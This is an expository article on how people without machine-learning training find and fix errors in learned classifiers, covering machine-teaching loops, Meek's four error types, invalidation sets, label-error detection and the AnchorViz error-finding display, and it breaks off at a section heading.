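# How people without machine-learning training find and fix errors in a learned classifier

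## Teaching a classifier without training in machine learning

A classifier sorts things into classes, for example by deciding whether an email is spam or whether a web page is about gardening. Machine learning builds classifiers from examples that people have already sorted, and this work has usually needed specialists. Since the early 2000s, some researchers have tried to give it to people who know the subject but nothing about learning algorithms, such as gardeners or paralegals. They call such a person the teacher. The teacher supplies examples, but the first classifier will make mistakes. The teacher then has to find those mistakes, work out their causes and fix them without understanding the mathematics.

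### A classifier for gardening pages

Simard, Amershi and colleagues (2017), in *Machine Teaching: A New Paradigm for Building Machine Learning Systems*, used the example of a teacher who wants to pick out the gardening pages on the web. The target concept is the rule, perhaps a vague one, that the teacher has in mind for deciding whether each page counts. A label is the right answer for a page, as given by the teacher, and the labelled pages make up the training set. The teacher can also search a much larger pool of unlabelled pages, called the sampling set.

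A learning algorithm, or learner, works on numbers, so features turn each page into numbers for it. One feature for the gardening teacher might count how often the words "soil", "seedling", "compost" and "prune" occur on a page.

The simplest common way to get from features to an answer is a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. Meek, Simard and Zhu (2016), in *Analysis of a Design Pattern for Teaching with Features and Labels*, write it as

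c(x) = sign(w · F(x) + b)

where F(x) is the list of feature values for page x, w the list of weights, and b a constant that does the threshold's work. Suppose the only feature is the count of gardening words, with a weight of 1 and a constant of −4. A pruning guide with eight such words scores 4 and comes out as gardening. A football report with none scores −4 and does not. The teacher never sets the weight or the constant. The learner picks them to fit the labels, and the teacher can change them only by changing labels or features.

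### Where the approach came from

*Interactive Machine Learning* (Fails and Olsen, 2003) describes Crayons, a tool for designers who wanted a computer to recognise things in a camera image. To teach it skin, a designer painted over a few patches of skin and background, looked at how the classifier coloured the rest of the picture, and painted again wherever it was wrong. The demonstration took three rounds. Crayons computed more than 150 features for every pixel and the algorithm chose among them, because Fails and Olsen didn't want designers to have to deal with features. Pinhanez (2019), in *Machine Teaching by Domain Experts*, credits them with coining the term "interactive machine learning", but says they still saw the expert's role as providing examples.

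Microsoft's ICE system gave the teacher more to do (Simard, Chickering and colleagues 2014, *ICE*). One person searches a collection of web pages, labels some of them, writes word lists to serve as features and reviews the errors, while the system retrains within seconds. In a test, people built classifiers for three topics from a public web directory. The researchers measured each classifier's recall (the share of pages on the topic that it flags) at the setting where precision (the share of flagged pages that are on the topic) was 80%. The cooking classifier took just under seven hours to build, used 767 labels and reached a recall of 90%. A conventional classifier trained on all 330,398 labels in the directory's training portion reached 93%. The ICE classifiers did worse on the other two topics, reaching 31% against the conventional classifier's 50% for science and mathematics, and 43%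 against 82% for video games.

Those are respectable results for a few hundred labels, but they are little evidence of how well untrained teachers would do, because the participants were members of the ICE team and some were machine-learning experts. Simard and colleagues noted that the best classifiers came from participants who were not machine-learning experts. They also described a more relevant case, in which a specialist on Microsoft's Cortana assistant with no machine-learning background took 135 minutes to build a classifier that recognises compliments such as "Cortana, you are great". They called the classifier high-precision but gave no figures.

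In the 2017 paper, Simard and colleagues turned this experience into a general programme they called "machine teaching". They defined it as research on making the teacher more productive, whereas machine-learning research aims to improve the learner. The paper is a position paper and reports no experiment.

The name "machine teaching" is unfortunate because it already had another meaning. *Machine Teaching* (Zhu, 2015) uses it for the problem of computing the best training set when one already knows the learning algorithm and the model it should produce. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a classifier that only has to find a cut-off between 0 and 1. To locate the cut-off to within 0.001, a learner needs on the order of 1,000 randomly drawn examples, or about ten if it can choose which points to have labelled. A teacher who knows the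 cut-off needs to give only two examples, one just below it and one just above.

The gardener, by contrast, does not know the algorithm. According to Simard and colleagues, teachers also do not know what program runs in their heads when they label a page, and if they did, they could write it down and skip the learning. Zhu and colleagues do allow for human experts who teach a text classifier, including by supplying features, so the two fields overlap. But Zhu's sense of "machine teaching" is still in use. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026), a review of how people correct computer-drawn outlines in images, uses the term for a teacher's choice of supervision with a particular learner in mind. Simard's group later began calling its own approach "interactive machine teaching", and Ramos, Meek and colleagues describe it in *Interactive machine teaching*.

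### What a teacher can pass on

Simard and colleagues listed five ways in which a teacher transfers knowledge.

The teacher chooses which examples to label, and this matters most when the concept is rare. If one web page in ten thousand is a book review, and a classifier needs about a thousand reviews to learn from, a teacher who labels pages at random would have to label about ten million. With a search box, the teacher can search for reviews directly and also look for unusual examples of the concept. Someone building a recipe classifier might search for "source of proteins" and discover recipes for insects.

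Next, the teacher labels pages. The 2017 scheme allows "undecided" as well as yes and no, for pages that are ambiguous or that the teacher hasn't made up their mind about.

Simard and colleagues use "schema" to mean knowledge of how concepts relate, such as that tennis is a sport and that tennis and soccer exclude each other. A schema is useful because one edit can change many labels. If the person teaching the gardening classifier has kept the pages of botanical gardens as a separate class, one edit moves them all into or out of "gardening".

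The teacher also helps define features. Engineers supply a template, such as the logarithm of one plus the number of words on a page that belong to some list, and the teacher fills in the list. The teacher contributes a sense of which features are meaningful. *Machine teaching*, a Microsoft feature article, gives the example of a system trained on only a few cars marked good or bad, which could learn that a good car is one whose licence plate has a 2 in fourth place. A person would point it to mileage and crash tests.

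The last way is decomposition, in which the teacher defines a concept in terms of simpler ones, each of which may itself be a taught classifier. For example, a teacher might use a classifier for bonsai pages as part of one for gardening pages.

Simard and colleagues expected teachers to make mistakes, which they called teaching "bugs", in all five. They described these bugs as common but did not count them.

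### Debugging, with a learner in place of a compiler

The 2017 paper uses the word "bug" as part of an extended comparison between teaching a classifier and programming. To fix a faulty program, a programmer inspects it, edits the code, compiles it and tests the result. A teacher follows the same steps with a faulty classifier, but edits or adds knowledge such as labels and features instead of code, and trains the classifier instead of compiling it. The labels, features and schema are the source code, and the learning algorithm is the compiler that turns them into something that runs. Few programmers read what their compiler produces, and by the same reasoning a teacher shouldn't have to understand the learning algorithm. Simard and colleagues accepted the drawback that an expert who tunes the algorithm by hand will always get a better classifier from it.

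The authors also informally asked dozens of software engineers whether they could write the game Tetris, and whether they could do it in a month. All said yes to the first question, and most were confident about the second. A handful of machine-learning experts, asked the same about teaching a computer to recognise kitchen utensils, mostly gave hedged answers to both questions. The authors attributed the difference to the engineers' habit of breaking problems into parts. That is plausible, but informal conversations about two quite different tasks can't establish it.

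The comparison with programming is weakest where a teacher most needs help, in finding and fixing errors. A programmer can usually trace a wrong result to a line of code. When the gardening classifier gets a page wrong, the cause may be a label the teacher gave another page an hour ago, or a word list that nobody has thought to write. Repairs are also less local than in programming. Simard and colleagues noted that a classifier retrained on additional examples can go wrong on pages that the old one got right.

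### The 2017 teaching loop

The procedure they proposed has two halves, and whether the learner can fit every label in the training set determines which half the teacher follows.

As long as the classifier gets every page in the training set right, the teacher searches the sampling set for a page it gets wrong, labels that page correctly and adds it to the training set. Suppose the gardening teacher has labelled only the pruning guide and the football report. They search for "balcony" and find a page about growing herbs with only three gardening words. The classifier gives it a score of −1, which is wrong. After the teacher adds this page to the training set, the learner changes the constant from −4 to −2. The classifier now gets all three pages right, and the teacher looks for another error.

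Next the teacher searches for "rose garden" and gets the visitor page of a botanical garden. It has nine gardening words and a high score, but the teacher does not consider it a gardening page. Once it is in the training set, no single weight and threshold can classify every training page correctly, because the pages with three and eight gardening words must come out positive while those with none and nine must come out negative.

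The teacher now begins the second half of the loop by checking the labels. If they decide that a botanical garden does count as gardening, they correct the label. If the label is right, they can see a difference between the pages that the existing features don't capture, and they have to add a feature that does. A second word list with "tickets", "café" and "opening hours" is enough here. The learner gives it a weight of −2 and again fits all the labels.

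| Page | Gardening words | Visitor words | Gardening page? | Score at the start | Score at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning guide | 8 | 0 | yes | 4 | 6 |
| Football report | 0 | 0 | no | −4 | −2 |
| Balcony herbs | 3 | 0 | yes | −1 | 1 |
| Botanical garden | 9 | 6 | no | 5 | −5 |

Adding a word list is the repair that takes the least effort. The teacher can also build a separate classifier for botanical gardens and use its output as a feature, or change the schema. The teacher adds a feature only after an error on the training set has shown the need for one, which keeps the classifier small. Diagnosing errors is harder in practice than it is with four pages, and Meek (2016) developed a scheme of four error types for this purpose in *A Characterization of Prediction Errors*.

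Simard and colleagues leave two steps of the loop unspecified. They wrote that finding errors effectively and deciding whether the classifier is good enough are both difficult and beyond the scope of their paper. As a stopgap for the second step, they suggested pausing when the teacher's time or money runs out.

### What the loop takes for granted

The search works only if the sampling set contains every important kind of page that the classifier will later process, though not necessarily in the same proportions. Simard and colleagues advised collecting unlabelled data indiscriminately, because storage costs very little compared with a teacher's time, and they warned that gaps would harm the classifier in unpredictable ways. If the sampling set has no pages from seed-swapping forums, the gardening teacher can't find the classifier's errors on those pages, however well they search.

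The second assumption, "feature completeness", concerns the language in which the teacher writes features. Whenever a teacher can meaningfully distinguish two pages of different classes, the tool must offer a feature that distinguishes them too. The toolmaker, not the teacher, must ensure this, and it is difficult. A gardener may recognise a shop's page at a glance from its layout, which a list of words can't express. The toolmaker could let teachers write any program as a feature, but Simard and colleagues pointed out that teachers would then have to become engineers.

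Even with a complete language, the teacher has to know which features to add. In the earlier ICE test, the video-games classifier missed pages about "clans" because its teacher did not know that players use the word for their teams, though adding it to a list would have taken seconds.

### Who the teachers are, and for which problems

Simard and colleagues estimate that the world has tens of thousands of machine-learning experts, hundreds of thousands of data scientists, and tens of millions of people who understand the meaning of a problem in their own field. The last group are the intended teachers, and Microsoft named lawyers, accountants, nurses and forklift operators among them. The intended problems are small and specific, with plenty of unlabelled material and nobody to label it. Examples include routing customer feedback about a start-up's new product to the right department and helping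 a paralegal sift through hundreds of thousands of briefs.

They thought the method unnecessary for problems where labelled data is abundant or where the data is useful without a person to interpret it. For such problems, including computer vision, speech understanding, genomics, click prediction and financial forecasting, they expected more from powerful algorithms and hardware.

Some of this work is now dated. The paper's main example of its principles in use was LUIS, a Microsoft service for building language-understanding models, which Microsoft shut down on March 31, 2026 in favour of a successor. Many people who would once have taught a classifier now write instructions for a language model. In *Automatic, Real-time Classification of User Feedback Using Large Language Models*, Maddock and colleagues (2026) report that they first offered research teams a conventional system designed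 for easy set-up, but few teams could spare the time to label a training set. The older work still informs the newer practice. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025), which presents a method for improving such instructions by collecting cases where they fail, cites machine teaching among its forerunners.

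## Working out what kind of error it is

In the 2017 loop, when the classifier gets a training page wrong, the teacher first checks the label and, if it is right, adds a feature. Choosing the wrong repair wastes time, and a teacher who changes a correct label to suit the classifier also teaches it something false. Meek tried to list every possible cause of a prediction error and work out which ones a computer can rule out before the teacher has to look.

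### Four kinds of error

Meek writes the target concept as c∗, so c∗(x) is the right answer for page x. The training set T consists of pairs (x, y) of a page and the label the teacher gave it. From T and the features F, the learner L produces a classifier c = L(F, T). A prediction error is any page for which c(x) ≠ c∗(x). C(F, L) is the set of all classifiers that L could produce from F with any training set. If the only feature is the count of the word "garden" and the learner is linear, C(F, L) contains the rules that put a single cut-off on the count and the rules that give every page the same answer.

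For a page x outside the training set T, Meek supposes that the teacher labels it correctly and adds it to T. The enlarged set, T′ = T ∪ {(x, c∗(x))}, then replaces T in the conditions for representation and learner errors.

| Error | Condition | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabeling | some (x, y) in T has y ≠ c∗(x) | correct the label |
| Representation | every c in C(F, L) has c(x) ≠ c∗(x) for some page in T | add a feature or allow a richer class of classifiers |
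| Learner | some c in C(F, L) has c(x) = c∗(x) for every page in T, but the learner returns a classifier that does not | change the learner or its settings |
| Boundary | c(x) ≠ c∗(x) for a page outside T, and L(F, T′) is right on every page in T′ | add the page to the training set |

A mislabeling error is a wrong label in the training set. The balcony page in the 2017 loop was a boundary error, and adding one more label fixed it.

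A representation error occurs when no classifier the learner could produce labels all the training pages correctly. One possible cause is feature blindness, where the learner has no feature that distinguishes two pages with different labels. Another is that the features record a difference, but the class of classifiers is too limited to use it.

A learner error occurs when the learner could have returned a classifier that fits the training set but returned one that doesn't. Most learners search for the classifier with the lowest loss, a number that measures how badly a classifier does. In an optimization error, some classifier that fits the training set has a lower loss than the one returned, but the search didn't find it. In an objective error, every classifier that fits has a higher loss than the one returned, so even a perfect search would return one that doesn't fit.

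Objective errors usually come from regularization, a penalty on large weights that is meant to help the classifier on new pages. Ten training pages are enough to produce one. Suppose nine never use the word "garden" and are not about gardening, while the tenth uses it once and is about gardening. A cut-off between 0 and 1 on the word's count classifies all ten correctly. But logistic regression, which turns the score w · F(x) + b into a probability, picks the weights that maximise the logarithm of the probability it gives to all the labels, minus λ times the size of w. With λ = 1 the best weight is exactly zero, because each unit of weight adds at most 0.9 to the log-probability and the penalty subtracts 1. The classifier then gives every page a 10% chance of being about gardening, and gets the tenth page wrong. Adding two more gardening pages like the tenth would correct this by raising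 the probability for all three to two thirds.

The example helps explain why Meek counts insufficient data as a kind of objective error, which can look odd. The term comes from earlier work he compares with his own. In *ModelTracker*, Amershi, Chickering and colleagues (2015) presented an interactive display that shows how a classifier does on each example, so that its builder can go straight to the errors. Meek says they used three informal causes of error: insufficient data, feature deficiencies and mislabeled data. He matches feature deficiencies to feature blindness. Treating insufficient data as objective error fits the ten pages, but a teacher would just as naturally blame a lack of data for the balcony page. That page is a boundary error, which the ModelTracker list leaves out. "It needs more data" can therefore describe either an objective error, which a smaller penalty fixes, or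 a boundary error, which needs a label in the right place.

Machine-learning practitioners used ModelTracker for six months on real models, often and at all stages of their work. In a controlled experiment, participants preferred it to traditional tools, and their models were no worse. These results are good evidence that people like to see errors one at a time, but weak evidence that it helps them diagnose errors better. They provide no evidence about people without machine-learning training.

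### Why the four cover every case

Meek's proof starts with the case where the classifier is wrong about a page in the training set. If any label in T is wrong, there is a mislabeling error. If all the labels are right but no classifier in C(F, L) gets every training page right, there is a representation error. If all the labels are right and some classifier in C(F, L) does get every training page right, the learner failed to return one, which is a learner error.

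A classifier may make no mistakes on the training set but misclassify a page outside it. The person can then add that page, with its correct label, to form a new training set T′ and retrain. If the new classifier gets every page in T′ right, the mistake was a boundary error. If it gets any wrong, the argument of the previous paragraph applies to T′.

The result guarantees that at least one of the four conditions holds whenever the classifier is wrong, but it doesn't identify which one caused a particular error, because several can hold at once. For example, a training set may contain a wrong label and also lack a feature, and the wrong label may be unrelated to the page the teacher is worried about.

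### Adding the page and retraining

Software can test for boundary errors using only the correct label for the page from the teacher. It adds the labelled page to the training set, retrains the classifier, and compares the new classifier's answers with all the labels. If they agree, the error is gone.

The test can misidentify the cause of an error, because the definition compares the classifier with the target concept and software can compare it only with the labels. Suppose the learner puts its cut-off halfway between the nearest pages of opposite labels. The teacher has labelled a page with one mention of "garden" as not gardening, a page with eight as gardening, and, by mistake, a sowing guide with five as not gardening. The cut-off is 6.5, so a new gardening page with six mentions is misclassified. When the teacher adds that page, the cut-off moves to 5.5 and every label fits. The test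 therefore identifies a boundary error, but the real cause was the sowing guide's label. If that label had been correct, the cut-off would have been 3 and the new page would have been classified correctly from the start.

### Ruling out the learner

Meek calls a learner consistent if it finds a classifier that fits the training set whenever one is available to it. Such a learner makes no learner errors, so any mistake the classifier makes on the training set comes from a wrong label or from the representation.

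Two very common learners, one-nearest-neighbour and logistic regression without a penalty, are consistent. One-nearest-neighbour gives a page the label of the most similar training page, so it memorises the training labels. In logistic regression, if some set of weights separates the two classes, multiplying those weights by ever larger numbers pushes the probability of the whole set of labels towards 1. A classifier with a page on the wrong side gives that page's label a probability of at most 1/2, so the probability of the whole set is also at most 1/2 and the classifier can't be the best. A k-nearest-neighbour learner that takes a vote among several pages is not consistent, because the neighbours can outvote a page's own label.

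Many practical learners use a penalty, and Meek accepts that it may be worth having because it can help on new pages. He suggests retraining with different penalties. In the ten-page example, the mistake disappears at λ = 0, so it is a learner error and the teacher doesn't need to look for another feature.

The 2017 procedure has no such step. Once the labels have passed inspection, it goes directly to a step marked "fix feature blindness". That name is too narrow, because some of the step's repairs also deal with classifiers that are too weak for their features. The procedure has no branch for learner errors. Simard and colleagues require a learner that is consistent in the statistical sense associated with Vladimir Vapnik, meaning that its error approaches the lowest its class of classifiers allows as the number of examples grows. A learner with a fixed regularization penalty can meet this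 requirement, because the penalty matters less as pages accumulate, but with only ten pages it can still get one wrong. Simard and colleagues separately remark that a procedure so sparing with features needs no traditional regularization, which protects their teacher from this problem. If a toolmaker misses that remark and leaves the usual penalty in place, teachers will write word lists to fix errors caused by the penalty.

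### A small set of pages to inspect

The remaining errors are wrong labels and representation errors. To help the teacher with these, Meek proposed the invalidation set, a smallest set of labelled examples that the learner cannot classify without error using the current features. The teacher reads those few examples instead of the whole training set.

Take three pages and one feature, the count of "garden". A football report has 0 and is not about gardening. A pruning guide has 3 and is. A furniture catalogue full of garden chairs has 12 and is not. A linear classifier needs a weight w and a constant b that satisfy

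b < 0,  3w + b > 0,  12w + b < 0.

The first two conditions force w to be positive. Then 12w + b is larger than 3w + b, which is above zero, so the last condition fails and no cut-off classifies all three pages correctly. Any two of them can be classified correctly. A cut-off at 1.5 works for the report and the guide, a reversed cut-off works for the guide and the catalogue, and the report and the catalogue have the same label. The invalidation set therefore consists of all three pages.

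With one feature, an invalidation set for a consistent linear learner has at most three pages. Paul Kirchberger proved in 1903 that a flat boundary can separate two finite sets of points in d dimensions if every selection of at most d + 2 of the points can be separated by some flat boundary. So if no flat boundary separates the whole training set, there must be a selection of d + 2 or fewer pages that none can separate. With |F| features, the limit is therefore |F| + 2 pages. For one-nearest-neighbour the limit is two, whatever the number of features, because that learner fails only when two pages with different labels have exactly the same feature values.

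The error on the furniture catalogue arises because the linear class is too weak to treat a middling count differently from both low and high ones. Strictly speaking, this is not feature blindness, since the counts 3 and 12 distinguish the pages and one-nearest-neighbour would get all three right from the same feature. The teacher can still fix the error by adding a feature, such as a list of furniture words, and will probably get a more sensible classifier than one that treats frequent use of "garden" as evidence against a page.

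Meek proved how large an invalidation set can be but gave no method for finding one. For a linear learner, a simple method is to remove pages from the training set one at a time, retrain each time, and put a page back only if removing it makes the rest separable. At most |F| + 2 pages remain, where |F| is the number of features. This limit grows as features are added, so the method may save little work for a large classifier. A teacher with five word lists reads at most seven pages, but one with a hundred may have to read 102 and notice how they conflict.

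Meek combined these pieces into an error-driven teaching protocol. It works much like the 2017 loop, but the learner must be consistent, and whenever the classifier disagrees with a training label, the system shows the teacher an invalidation set to check for a wrong label. If every label in the set is right, the features are insufficient, as Meek and colleagues proved for any consistent learner. Meek called the protocol idealized and did not test it with teachers.

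### Why a person has to decide

Meek argues for keeping the teacher in this step with an example of two pages. The first is labeled 1 and the second 0, and the learner has no features yet, so it gives both the same answer and gets one wrong. The target concept may be 1 for every page, in which case the second label is a mistake. Or both labels may be right, and the learner lacks a feature that has the value 5 on the first page and 7 on the second. The training set, the features and the learner's error are identical in the two situations, so an algorithm that receives only these must give the same diagnosis in both and be wrong in one. The teacher can do better because they know something about the pages that isn't in the labels or the features.

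With more data, software can make good guesses about which labels are wrong, but it still can't always tell a wrong label from a hard picture. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, ran 66 image classifiers on the 50,000 validation pictures of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs that people have since relabelled twice. All 66 classifiers disagreed with the original label on 1,892 pictures. Among those with a settled answer, 61% had a wrong label, against 11.1% in the whole collection. Such a test is supposed to find correctly labelled pictures of a single object that no classifier recognises, but only 11% were of this kind. Disagreement by every classifier is therefore a strong sign that a label is wrong, but acting on it automatically would damage hundreds of correct labels. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) gives a medical example, in which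 a harmless mole mislabelled "melanoma" can keep a classifier as uncertain during training as a correctly labelled mole that is hard to recognise.

Guo also had two vision-language models judge the labels in ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs. The models found errors in 4.0% of the sample, while a human annotator who worked without seeing the labels found errors in 10%, most of which the models missed.

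People are not a perfect reference either. The two relabellings of ImageNet agree on whether the original label was right for 86% of the pictures. Meek defines errors relative to a single fixed c∗, so every label is either right or wrong. While a teacher is still deciding how to label botanical gardens, "mislabeling error" has no settled meaning for those labels.

### Learners that memorise

The scheme is least useful with a learner that can fit almost anything. If the features give every page a different value and the learner is one-nearest-neighbour, the learner fits any labels the teacher chooses. C(F, L) therefore always contains a classifier that is correct on T′, so by definition no mistake is a representation error. If the labels are correct, every mistake on a new page is a boundary error, because adding the page to the training set corrects it.

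Simard and colleagues mention an extreme case of this problem, in which the feature is a hash, a number computed from a page's text that is practically unique to the page and unrelated to its meaning. A one-nearest-neighbour classifier that uses only the hash gets every training page right and can only guess about the rest. The teacher would keep adding pages, each of which would seem to fix an error, and would never reach the half of the loop where they add features. Even two pages with identical features but different labels cause no training error until both are in the training set. With such a learner, the blindness shows only on new pages, where errors are as frequent after 500 labels as after 50.

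Current search systems have a similar problem. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) studied models that represent each document and each query as a list of d numbers and return the documents whose lists best match the query's. They proved that when d is too small, no query can retrieve some sets of documents. If every possible set of k documents out of n must outscore the rest by 2γ for some query, then the number of such sets cannot exceed (1 + 1/γ)^d. They then wrote 50,000 short documents about what people like, with queries such as "who likes apples?" Leading models struggled to place even 20% of the right documents in their top hundred.

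To test whether the cause was a lack of suitable training data, Weller and colleagues trained one model on similar questions, and its recall in the top ten rose from almost nothing to 2.8% at most. When they trained it on the test questions themselves, it learned them, so Meek's add-and-retrain test would have classified many of those mistakes as boundary errors. Training on similar questions was more revealing, and a teacher can do the same by labeling several pages of the kind that went wrong, holding one back from training, and checking whether the classifier now gets it right. In a version with 46 documents, a language model that read all of them together answered all 1,000 queries correctly. The documents therefore contained the necessary information, but the retrieval models could not represent all the combinations.

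Memorisation also hides wrong labels. Meek's protocol involves looking for training pages where the classifier's prediction differs from the label, but once the classifier has memorised a wrong label, its prediction matches that label. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, measured this effect in image classifiers trained on data in which 8% to 58% of the labels were wrong. After two passes through the training data, the share of labels that differed from a classifier's predictions was close to the true share of wrong labels. After forty passes, it had fallen to between 0.0% and 1.9%.

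Their remedy uses the gradient, the change to the network's weights that would make it fit an example's label better. As the network learns to fit a label, this change shrinks, but its pattern across the weights remains. A cat labelled "dog" has a pattern unlike those of real dogs. The method finds the class whose average pattern is closest to the example's, computes the pattern again with that class as the label, and flags the example if the new label fits better. On the fully trained models, it found 31–72% of the wrong labels, and 94–98% of the examples it flagged were mislabelled. This is consistent with Meek's argument, because the method relies on the rest of each class to show what a typical member looks like. It does much worse when classes resemble each other. On one dataset with a hundred classes, it found 54% of the wrong labels when the correct and assigned classes were unrelated,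 and 28% when they were related. Someone teaching a classifier to recognise gardening texts could expect such a tool to catch a football report labelled as gardening more often than a doubtful label on a text about a botanical garden.

### Tracing a mistake to training labels

Instead of searching for wrong labels in general, a teacher may want to know which ones are responsible for a particular mistake. Cadamuro, Gilad-Bachrach and Zhu, in *Debugging Machine Learning Models*, turned this into an optimisation problem. Given one or more test errors, they look for the set of label changes Δ that minimises

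Fixloss(Δ) + λ · Complexity(Δ),

where Fixloss is the loss on those errors after retraining with the changed labels, and Complexity counts or measures the changes. For ordinary linear regression they solved the problem exactly. With a single error, the best label to change belongs to the training item most similar to it, by a measure that allows for how the features vary together. For more complicated learners they ranked the training items by approximate similarity. They tried this on flight delays, with 500,000 training examples, an ensemble of decision trees, and at most 100 changed labels. Measures of similarity that took account of the trees' structure often repaired the errors several times as well as plain distance between feature values did, when the number of changes was small.

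The method assumes that the cause lies in the training data. When the cause is something else, it still returns labels to change. If the teacher has labelled only the football report and the pruning guide, the classifier misclassifies the furniture catalogue as gardening. The smallest change that corrects this is to relabel the pruning guide as not gardening, which is false. Cadamuro and colleagues meant the output as a set of items for a developer to inspect, and they left testing with people for later. Inspecting the items could have helped here too, since a teacher who sees the guide and the catalogue side by side will notice what distinguishes them.

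Newer methods estimate how much each training example influenced a large model. According to *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026), the TRAK method can separate examples with a large influence from those with a small one, but its exact ranking may be far from the true one. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) reports that methods which follow the training run go wrong when their formula assumes a different training procedure from the one used. A teacher can therefore use these tools to get a short list of examples to check, as long as they don't assume the top one caused the error.

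### Missing evidence and unused evidence

There is a clear test for feature blindness when the learner's exact input is available. If two examples with different correct answers reach the learner as identical inputs, no labels or training can help it tell them apart. *Certified Interface Aliases* (2026) constructs such pairs for vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. Software shrinks each picture before the model receives it, and two visibly different pictures can become identical in the process.

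*Representable but Unlearned* (2026) uses the same idea to measure how much error blindness causes. It groups the examples whose encoded inputs are identical. The best any function can do is give each group its average answer, so the error of that function is a floor for every learner. If three pages have the same word counts and the teacher has labelled two of them as gardening, any classifier gets at least one of the three wrong. Any error the classifier makes above the floor has another cause. This measurement would be easy to build into a teaching tool. A low floor proves little, though, because the learner may still be unable to tell apart pages with different encodings. Encoding each page as a hash, for example, would bring the floor down to zero.

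For medical images, *CANDOR* (2026) loosens the requirement that inputs be identical. Before anyone trains a classifier on a fixed encoder's output, it checks whether examples that are close together in that output have different labels.

Large models often answer wrongly even when their internal values contain the evidence for the right answer. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal values, could read the positions of points in a chart from the vision component with 100% accuracy, although the models failed to list the coordinates correctly. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) estimated how common this is for questions about an object's colour, material or shape. Their probe found the evidence for the right answer in 84.4% of one model's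 errors and 70.0% of another's. Because a probe can miss evidence or find it by luck, they also ran it on pictures with the surroundings blurred or noise added to the object, and used the results to derive lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0%.

They then made the models attend more to the part of the picture containing the object. This corrected 25.2% of the errors where the probe had found evidence and 12% of the others, so the diagnosis did predict which errors were more likely to be corrected, though most errors in both groups remained. The finding gives teachers less reason to assume that a feature is missing whenever the labels are right. If a probe can recover the evidence, the error is not feature blindness in Meek's sense, but it may still come from a weak class of classifiers, a poor search, or too few examples, and the probe cannot distinguish among these causes.

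## Finding errors the classifier does not reveal

Simard and colleagues told the teacher to search the sampling set for the classifier's errors but did not say how. The sampling set has no labels, so nothing marks those errors.

### Why a classifier can be sure and wrong

In uncertainty sampling, a common method, the teacher labels the pages whose classification is least certain. Logistic regression gives a page with score s a probability of 1/(1 + e^−s) of being about gardening, so these are the pages with scores near 0.

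At the end of the 2017 loop, the gardening classifier starts from −2, adds 1 for each gardening word and subtracts 2 for each visitor word. Suppose the sampling set contains a page about growing orchids on a windowsill, which mentions bark, misting and aerial roots but no word on either list. It scores −2, the same as the football report, and gets a 12% chance of being about gardening. Uncertainty sampling will select every page scoring between −1 and 1 before the orchid page. Labelling those pages changes the weights and the constant, but the orchid page and the football report will still have the same score, whatever the weights.

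The classifier can make the opposite mistake with even higher confidence. Just before the teacher labelled the botanical garden's page, the classifier gave it a score of 7, a probability of 99.9%.

In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011) call high-confidence errors "unknown unknowns" and low-confidence errors "known unknowns". Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* gives the example of photos that may show a cat. A person checks a photo if the model's confidence is low, but nobody checks it if the confidence is high.

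### Random pages

Reading random pages avoids this problem but is slow when the error affects a rare kind of page. If one page in 2,000 is about orchids, the chance of meeting at least one in 200 random draws is

1 − (1 − 1/2,000)^200 ≈ 9.5%.

For an even chance, the teacher would have to read nearly 1,400 pages.

Finding a missed page of a rare kind by reading random pages takes even longer if the classifier gets most pages of that kind right. Attenberg and colleagues consider a classifier for hate speech, which they assume appears on one web page in a thousand. If the classifier is right about 95% of the pages in each class, a reviewer has to read about 20,000 random pages to find one hateful page that it labeled harmless. The reviewer will also find about 1,000 harmless pages that it labeled hateful.

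### What each kind of search can find

A teacher has other places to look, and each hides something different.

| Where the teacher looks | What turns up | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Pages containing a keyword | Rare kinds of page that the teacher can name | Kinds the teacher doesn't think of, or that use other words |
| Random pages | Common errors of any kind | Rare errors |
| Pages with scores near 0 | Mostly boundary errors, which one more label fixes | Confident errors |
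| Pages the classifier accepts | False alarms, such as the botanical garden | Pages it wrongly rejects, such as the orchids |
| Pages where a chosen feature fires | Words with a second meaning, such as "prune" in a recipe for dried fruit | Pages that no feature describes |
| Pages on which a second classifier disagrees | Errors that only one of the two makes | Errors that both make |

The second classifier is useful only if it works from different information. A classifier that uses the same two word lists as the first can't tell the orchid page from a football page either, but one that uses every word on a page might accept the orchid page because it shares "watering" and "pots" with labelled gardening pages.

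### AnchorViz

The hardest errors to find are those that the classifier makes with high confidence and the teacher hasn't thought of. *AnchorViz* (Chen, Suh and colleagues, 2018) presents a display intended to help find them.

The display is a circle with the pages as dots inside it. To make an "anchor", the teacher drags one or more pages onto the rim to stand for a concept, such as restaurant menus. The dots then move towards the anchors they resemble. The software measures resemblance by the words that pages share, on a scale from 0 to 1. If v_k is a page's similarity to anchor k, and A_k is that anchor's place on the rim, the page's position is

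Σ_k (v_k / Σ_j v_j) · A_k,

which is an average of the anchors' places, weighted by similarity. Suppose the menu anchor is at (1, 0) and a catering anchor is at (0, 1). A page with a similarity of 0.6 to menus and 0.2 to catering appears at (0.75, 0.25). A page with similarities of 0.06 and 0.02 appears at the same point, so a dot close to an anchor may resemble it only slightly, as long as it resembles the other anchors even less.

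Each dot's colour shows the classifier's prediction for that page. Chen and colleagues give the example of a food blogger teaching a classifier to find recipes. Menus are not recipes, so the dots near the menu anchor should all have the colour for "not a recipe". The blogger sees one that doesn't, opens it and finds a caterer's page. They label it as not a recipe and make a catering anchor to pull in similar pages. If the classifier still gets the page wrong after retraining, it probably needs a feature for catering.

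A misplaced dot can reveal feature blindness because the display compares all the words on the pages, while the classifier uses only the teacher's word lists. The gardening classifier has the same features for the orchid page and the football report, but an anchor made from a page about house plants would attract the orchid page much more strongly.

### How well AnchorViz worked

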